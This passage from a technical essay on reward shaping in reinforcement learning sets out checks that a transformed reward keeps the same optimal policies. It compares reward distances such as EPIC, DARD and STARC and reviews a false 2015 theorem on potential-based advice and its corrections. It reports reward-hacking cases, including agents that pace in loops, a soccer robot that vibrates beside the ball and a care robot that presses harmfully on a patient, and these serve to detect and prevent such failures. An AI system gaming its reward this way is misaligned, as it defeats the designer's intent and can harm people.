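The second check tests the code that will run in training. The engineer collects complete episodes from one starting state, calculates each episode's discounted return under both signals, and subtracts the original return from the transformed one. Potential shaping gives the same difference, $-\Phi(s_0)$, for every episode. If the engineer also multiplied the signal by $k$, they subtract $k$ times the original return instead.

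If the shaping term omits the discount factor, as in the earlier mistake, and the potential is 10 in both dry states, the term adds 0 to the discounted return on the short route and 1.9 on the long one. Comparing one trip by each route reveals the error, but a thousand trips by the short route alone would not. The sampling policy should therefore try every action in every state it reaches.

If the difference in return before and after the transformation is constant over every possible trajectory from the starting state, the transformation can only be potential shaping, apart from changes to transitions the agent can never reach. This follows from the catalogue of reward changes by Skalse and colleagues. A sample of trajectories can't show that the difference is constant over all of them.

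The difference can also vary between episodes when the acceptable policies are unchanged. Redistribution over next states, as in the puddle example, gives differences of $-9$ and 1 that average zero, so the engineer should also compare averages for each route. If the potential changes during training, the difference will vary too, and the engineer should compare each episode's difference with the starting potential used at that time.

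### 3. Look for loops and test every ending

Short episodes may contain few loops, so loops need their own check. Suppose a loop of $n$ steps from state $s$ collects a discounted added reward of $L$. Repeating it forever collects

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma^n},$$

which under potential shaping equals $-\Phi(s)$ for every loop through $s$. Under the earlier bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, going forward and back gives $3/0.19 \approx 15.8$, while standing still gives 0. The added term therefore favours pacing back and forth.

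With a small model, the engineer can check all loops at once by solving the task with the added reward alone, first for the highest return from each state and then for the lowest. If the added term is potential shaping, the two returns are equal in every state.

In a larger task, a high shaped return with little success is a warning sign. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, flag a reward function when the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20%. They call this a heuristic, not proof of reward hacking. The heuristic gave false alarms on running and hopping tasks, where the agent earns reward at every step and there is no simple measure of success.

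The next check starts with a list of every way an episode can stop, such as reaching the goal, an accident, a time limit or an operator pressing a button. It then repeats the subtraction from the second check on at least one trajectory for each. With a potential of $-20$ at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the difference is $-16.2$ on the short route and $-14.58$ on the long one, and this mismatch reveals the mistake.

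If episodes have a time limit, the engineer has to read the learner's code to see how it handles the cut-off. The final potential should be set to zero only if the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the task. If the learner adds an estimate of the last state's remaining value, the potential should not be set to zero, because a correct estimate for the shaped problem is already lower by that potential.

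### 4. Recompute the budget

If the engineer has scaled a cost by $k$ or shaped it, the budget $d$ has to move to the corrected value $d'$ given earlier. Two fixed policies with different costs are enough to check the arithmetic, because each policy's slack should satisfy

$$d' - J_{C'}(\pi) = k\,\big(d - J_C(\pi)\big).$$

In the earlier example, the cost is doubled and the starting potential is 0.4. With the correct budget of 0.6, the slack is 1 for always staying dry and $-1$ for always taking the wet corridor, double the original 0.5 and $-0.5$. If the budget stays at 0.5, the slacks are 0.9 and $-1.1$. Always staying dry still meets the budget and always taking the wet corridor still exceeds it, so a test that recorded only pass or fail would miss the error.

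This check cannot detect a wrong estimate of the cost or a wrong assumption about where episodes start. Limits on the cost of single episodes, or on the cost from each state separately, need the other corrections given earlier.

### 5. Measure the distance between the signals

When a task is too large to solve, a distance between rewards can give a rough comparison without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the first such distance, EPIC. It replaces each reward by

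$$R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states with the same distribution and $A$ is a random action. Adding a potential with average $\bar\Phi$ changes the four terms by $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, $\gamma^2\bar\Phi - \gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s) - \gamma\bar\Phi$ and $\gamma\bar\Phi - \gamma^2\bar\Phi$, which add up to zero. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two resulting rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which ignores scale and runs from 0 to 1.

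Because EPIC samples $S$ and $S'$ independently, it also uses rewards for impossible moves, such as a jump across the building. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed DARD, which instead draws next states from a model of the environment. The table compares both with the STARC metrics from the previous section.

| Distance | Changes it ignores | Transition probabilities | Limit on regret |
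|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Not used | For optimal policies, if the sample covers their behaviour |
| DARD | Potential shaping, positive scaling | Needs a model | None proved |
| STARC | Potential shaping, positive scaling, redistribution over next states | Needs a model or samples | For every pair of policies, with a matching lower bound |

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret under reward $R_A$ of using a policy that is optimal under another reward is at most

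$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}.$$

$K$ is large if the optimal policies often make moves that are rare in the sample. With five states, two actions and equal weight on all 50 combinations of state, action and next state, $K$ is 50 in a deterministic environment like the corridor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the upper bound on regret is then 8,000 times the distance multiplied by the reward's size, which is useful only when the distance is extremely small.

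Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also object to measuring regret against the reward's size, because a large potential increases that size without changing the gap between the best and worst policies. They show that EPIC can be above zero for rewards that rank policies identically in every environment, and that DARD can still depend on impossible moves. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric.

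#### A comparison by hand

Take the three routes from the first section: the wet corridor worth 9, the dry route worth 8.1 and the gravel path worth 8.0. Use "always take the dry route" as the fixed policy for STARC. After the first step there are no more decisions, so the only entries that can differ from zero are those for the first choice. Each equals that route's return minus 8.1:

$$(0.9,\ 0,\ -0.1).$$

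Dividing by the vector's length, about 0.906, gives $(0.994, 0, -0.110)$.

If an engineer doubles the rewards and adds a starting potential of 10, the routes are worth 8, 6.2 and 6. The entries become $(1.8, 0, -0.2)$, which give the same vector after division, so the distance is 0. If the engineer instead raises the gravel path's worth to 8.5, the entries are $(0.9, 0, 0.4)$, or $(0.914, 0, 0.406)$ after division. The distance is

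$$\sqrt{(0.994-0.914)^2 + (-0.110-0.406)^2} \approx 0.52.$$

The wet corridor is still optimal, but the distance is above zero because the two lower-ranked routes have swapped ranks. This measure is too strict for a designer who needs only the best policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders several measures by strength. The weakest requires only that the two rewards agree on the best action, and the strongest require the rewards or action values to match.

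The number 0.52 is also meaningful only relative to the fixed policy. The same comparison gives 0.33 when the fixed policy is "always take the wet corridor", and only a result of zero means the same thing whichever policy is fixed.

#### Distances in practice

Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that matched a shaped version of the true reward on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. In a simulation of bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and 0 under DARD. A policy trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, a reward learned from comparisons was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one fitted directly (0.165 against 0.182), but its policy earned only 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the directly fitted reward. DARD ranked these two rewards correctly. However, DARD works poorly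 when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, as with a robot that has short time steps and a distance-based reward.

EPIC's use of impossible moves helps if those moves may become possible later, but it mostly adds noise for a learned reward in an environment that will stay the same.

STARC distances estimated from samples also contain errors. In a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance was 0. Their estimate for the negated reward was 1.71, and the ranking of all the rewards was as expected. An engineer can allow for this error by first measuring the distance between the original reward and a deliberately shaped copy, then using that distance as a baseline.

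*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses missing data. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. When transitions are missing, EPIC and DARD average over rewards that nobody has recorded. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds further averages to cope with these gaps. Nyanhongo et al. also object that calculating the values for STARC can take about as much work as training a policy, which these distances were meant to avoid.

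*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether EPIC distance predicts how well a trained policy performs. It tested rewards written by language models and found almost no rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the benchmark's own reward and the trained policy's score ($-0.08$ on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another). Average distances were mostly between 0.2 and 0.45, where the regret bound allows almost any result. A distance of that size means the engineer has written a different reward, which may train a better or worse policy.

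### 6. Train on both signals

The final test is to train several policies on each signal and record the original cost for each policy. The return under the training signal cannot replace this measurement. In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), agents trained on two different rewards earned average returns of 100 and 75 but had the same ground-truth score of 0.9. A benchmark's own reward can also fail to reflect harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated care robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

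The record should cover the training episodes too, because Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that even exact shaping can increase early deaths. It should also include task success, because in one test in *RECREG* (2026), potential-based shaping made a learner settle on the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) reports cumulative violations at the end of training, averaged over three random seeds when comparing settings for one of its baselines. Three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If $n$ independent trials contain no violation, the upper 95% bound $q$ on the violation rate solves

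$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n.$$

| Independent trials without a violation | Upper 95% bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A trained policy that completes 300 episodes safely may still cause harm in about one episode in a hundred. If the policies trained on the original and transformed signals both complete 300 episodes safely, the transformation could still have raised the rate of harm from zero to nearly 1%. One harmful episode in 300 raises the upper bound on a policy's rate of harm to about 1.6%.

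What counts as a trial depends on what is being tested. Three hundred episodes with one trained policy can put an upper bound on that policy's violation rate, but they count as only one trial of the training method. If ten training runs all produce safe policies, up to 26% of future runs could still produce an unsafe one. When a language model writes the signal, each new signal needs its own test. On one task, Wang and colleagues found that success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across generated rewards, but only 0.3 across training seeds.

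The engineer should fix the number of test episodes in advance and sample their starting states from those expected in use. Testing several penalties and choosing the one with the fewest violations biases that count downward, so the chosen penalty needs new test runs.

A budget on average cost needs a different calculation. If the robot takes the wet corridor on half its trips, the average cost over 300 trips has a 95% margin of error of about 0.057, too wide to distinguish a true cost of 0.5 from one of 0.55. Average cost is even harder to estimate when accidents are rare and severe. If one accident can cost 1,000, 300 episodes without an accident are still consistent with an expected cost of about 10 per episode.

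## Whether claims of lossless transformation have misled safety practice

A claim that a transformation loses nothing can mislead an engineer even when nobody is careless. The theorem behind it may be false, or it may be true but cited for a procedure that doesn't meet its conditions. Even if the theorem applies, the engineer may then skip a test of something it doesn't cover. Research papers contain examples of all three, and the clearest is a false theorem that stood for five years.

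### A false theorem about advice

Potentials are awkward for giving advice about actions. Suppose an expert wants a robot to turn right in two neighbouring states, and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. Without discounting, turning right in one state and then again in the other earns $1 - 1 = 0$, so the robot gets no extra reward for following the advice. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015), Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues proposed that the expert write the advice as an ordinary reward $R^\dagger$, which a program then turns into a potential. They claimed that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the advice is.

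The program learns a second value function, $\Phi(s,a)$, alongside the values for the task. It trains this function on the negated advice, $-R^\dagger$, and uses the latest estimates as a changing potential:

$$F = \gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s',a') - \Phi_t(s,a).$$

Once the estimates settle, $\Phi(s,a)$ equals $-R^\dagger(s,a)$ plus the average of $\gamma\Phi(s',a')$, so the shaping reward averages $R^\dagger(s,a)$. Harutyunyan and colleagues presented this as a strength, because the learner receives the advice as the expert wrote it. But adding an arbitrary reward can change the optimal policies, so this conflicts with the claim that the method leaves them unchanged.

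The error is in the telescoping sum. Harutyunyan and colleagues started it at time 0, which leaves $-\Phi_0(s,a)$, and concluded that nothing is left over if the potential starts at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this holds only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action at time $t$, the leftover term is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, and by then the potential is no longer zero. This term differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. In ordinary shaping, the leftover term is the same for every action in a state and doesn't affect the choice.

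In the corridor, suppose the advice is a reward of 1 for choosing the long route. The potential of that choice settles at $-1$, and every other potential settles at 0. Choosing the long route then earns a shaping reward of 1, which raises its value from 8.1 to 9.1, so the robot abandons the short route, which has a value of 9.

Behboudian and colleagues built their counterexample on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earned 1, every other move earned 0, and the discount factor was 0.3. The advice was deliberately bad, giving an extra 1 for moving away from the goal. Entering the goal from a neighboring square is worth 1, but an agent that gets the advice in full can step away and come back forever, earning 1 on every other step, for a discounted total of $1/(1 - 0.09) \approx 1.10$. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy. Raising the initial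 exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference.

The experiments in the 2015 paper could not have exposed the problem, because all the advice in them was good. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, the advice was to go right or down. In a pole-balancing task, it was to push the cart the way the pole was leaning. In the last tenth of training, agents with this advice kept the pole up for an average of 9,982 steps out of 10,000, compared with 5,115 for agents without it. Harutyunyan and colleagues remarked that adding the advice directly would make a perfectly balanced pole suboptimal, since a pole that never leans earns no advice reward, but the same objection applies to their method once the potential has settled.

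A single test with bad advice would probably have revealed the mistake. A proof of invariance makes such a test look pointless, which may be why nobody ran one.

### Repairing the advice method

Adding $\Phi_t(s,a)$ back to the learned values before choosing an action restores the guarantee. With this correction, agents on the four squares found the optimal path despite the bad advice. But when Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected agents good advice, the agents learned more slowly than those with no advice. The potential grows more negative as the agent learns it, so the correction takes away more than the earlier shaping rewards added. In the corridor, once the estimates have settled, the correction removes exactly the 1 that the advice contributed.

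Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed a different method, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its task values from the original reward and the advice values separately, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q_t(s,a) - \xi_t\,\Phi_t(s,a).$$

The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no influence, so an agent that keeps exploring and learning can still reach an optimal policy. In the tests, PIES overcame the bad advice. When the advice was good, it learned faster than an unadvised agent, although the gain was small on the four squares.

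The guarantee covers only the end of training. Suppose the advice for the long route is worth 10 instead of 1, and the robot already knows both routes' values. It then prefers the long route until $\xi$ falls below 0.09, which takes 46 episodes with $C = 50$. If the advice had favoured a dangerous route, the robot would have taken that route 46 times. Behboudian and colleagues also tuned the fading to the advice, using $C = 5$ for the bad advice and $C = 50$ for the good. An engineer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't do this in advance.

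### Corrected exploration bonuses

Exploration bonuses raise the same problem on a larger scale. When task rewards are rare, engineers often give an agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus can change the optimal policy. For example, an agent may stay in front of a screen of random images because the images never become predictable. Bonuses can also encourage risk. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained with random network distillation (RND), a common novelty bonus, tend to seek out dangerous situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

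*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives a correction called PBIM. The agent receives its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts their total, adjusted for discounting. If the robot gets a bonus of 1 for its first step on the three-step long route, the last step subtracts $1/0.81 \approx 1.23$, which is worth 1 at the start, so the route's total stays at 8.1.

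Generalised reward matching (GRM), from the same paper, lets the program subtract bonuses earlier or in parts. It must subtract each bonus exactly once by the end of the episode, and never before giving it. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the optimal policies can be written in this form.

Both proofs assume that episodes end and that the bonus doesn't depend on actions the agent has yet to take. Most novelty bonuses meet the second condition, but Forbes and colleagues point out that most "empowerment" bonuses do not, because they reward an agent for how much its future actions could influence the world.

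Taking a bonus back much later can require a very large penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode becomes a deduction of about 23,000 on the last. When some of the same researchers tried PBIM on Montezuma's Revenge, the agent never earned any task reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GRM did best when it took each bonus back after one step, but still did significantly worse than the uncorrected bonus. When the researchers adapted PIES to fade out the bonus by the midpoint of training, performance fell sharply as the bonus neared zero and never recovered.

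The new method, ADOPS, changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse a preference. It estimates the task value and the bonus value separately. If an action is worse than the current policy for the task, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse overall. If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the bonus if necessary to keep the action at least as good overall.

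In the corridor, a bonus of 1 for the long route would raise its value to 9.1. With exact values, ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.9, so the short route stays ahead. But if the program wrongly estimates the long route's task value at 9.2, it ranks that route above the short one and leaves the whole bonus in place.

| Method | What happens to the advice or bonus | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
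| PIES | Its influence fades to zero | Enough learning after the influence has gone |
| PBIM | The last step takes it all back | Episodes end, and bonuses don't depend on later actions |
| GRM | Later steps take it back exactly once | The same as PBIM |
| ADOPS | It changes only if it would reverse a preference | Accurate values, and training that settles only on "stable" policies |

A policy is unstable, in this sense, if changing one action in one state gives a policy that is strictly better under any mixture of the two. Forbes and colleagues argue that any competent learner would leave such a policy, which is plausible but assumes something about training, not about the reward. An engineer can check PBIM's conditions by reading the code for the bonus, but checking ADOPS's conditions requires judging how accurate a neural network's estimates are.

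All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the uncorrected bonus. The best, which phases in the correction as the estimates improve, was significantly better over 20 runs ($p = 0.038$). Weakening the assumptions about the bonus therefore improved learning but made the guarantee harder to verify.

### A disputed claim about learned potentials

The 2026 method that learns a potential from a vision-language model raises a different doubt, because the theorem its paper cites is true. Given two images of a robot's workspace, the model judges which is closer to a goal described in words. The method fits a potential to these judgments, retrains it periodically, and recomputes the shaping rewards for stored transitions.

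*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* argues that, under potential-based shaping, a vision language model's wrong judgments can slow learning but cannot make a suboptimal policy optimal. It uses this argument to justify using small, cheap models. On seven robot-arm tasks, these models' judgments were right between 48% and 75% of the time, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image.

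In the August 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma questions whether Devlin and Kudenko's theorem covers recomputing the potentials. If the program updates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old value for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. The wrong route can then look better, as it did in the corridor when a program looked up potentials too late.

If the program refreshes both potentials, the terms cancel, but the learner faces a series of fixed shaping problems instead of the single changing one in the theorem. Bahrpeyma finds that the published description doesn't make clear which version the program uses, and lists the guarantee as claimed but unverified.

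The second reading seems more likely, since the published algorithm recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated model and its description includes no old potentials. If so, the doubt is less serious, because by the 1999 theorem each fixed problem has the original policy ordering, including the last one if the potential stops changing. It is still unclear whether a neural network can adapt as the shaping rewards change, but this is the replay question discussed earlier rather than a flaw in the algebra.

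The experiments also favour the method. Similar judgments interfered with learning on three of the five main tasks when used directly as a reward, but sped up learning on all five when used as a potential. In a separate test, the researchers replaced the model with a program whose judgments were always wrong, and agents still learned to open a door, though slowly at first.

The claim that label quality affects only the speed of learning could still lead a safety engineer to skip measuring harm during training, which the proof does not justify. These experiments measured task return, not collisions or damage, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's lava task showed that even exact shaping can increase harm early in training.

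### Evidence from practice

Many researchers are careful about what they have proved. Ng and colleagues limited their converse to cases without further assumptions about the environment, and Harutyunyan and colleagues repeated the qualification. The vision-language paper sets the potential to zero in terminal states and warns that bad labels could make learning slower than it would be without shaping. Harutyunyan also co-authored the paper that refuted her theorem, and Forbes and colleagues reported that their own earlier methods failed on Montezuma's Revenge. DPO's phrase "without loss of generality" is easier to misread, but the theorem behind it is sound under its conditions.

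Much successful work never relied on a guarantee. The human-designed rewards in the robot-arm experiments are not potential-based, yet they are usually a strong baseline. Bahrpeyma describes a system in which a teaching program adjusts the weights of extra rewards as a robot improves. It outperformed hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle, without any proof that the optimal policies stay the same. Bahrpeyma could assess 21 of the survey's methods that add a changing shaping reward, and only six have an exact guarantee. The survey doesn't cover every method, but it suggests that many engineers judge a shaping reward by its results.

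Following the proofs also prevents real failures. Besides the bicycle that rode in circles, Forbes and colleagues describe a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Using closeness to the ball as a potential removes the incentive to do this. On the button-pressing task, the human-designed reward led to suboptimal policies that the learned potential avoided.

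None of these papers traces harm in a deployed system to a claim that a transformation was lossless. The documented failures happened in gridworlds, games and simulators. The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems have been unaffected, because such a case would be hard to recognise from outside. An investigator would need the reward from before and after the change, and would have to know that the engineer had relied on a proof instead of a test.
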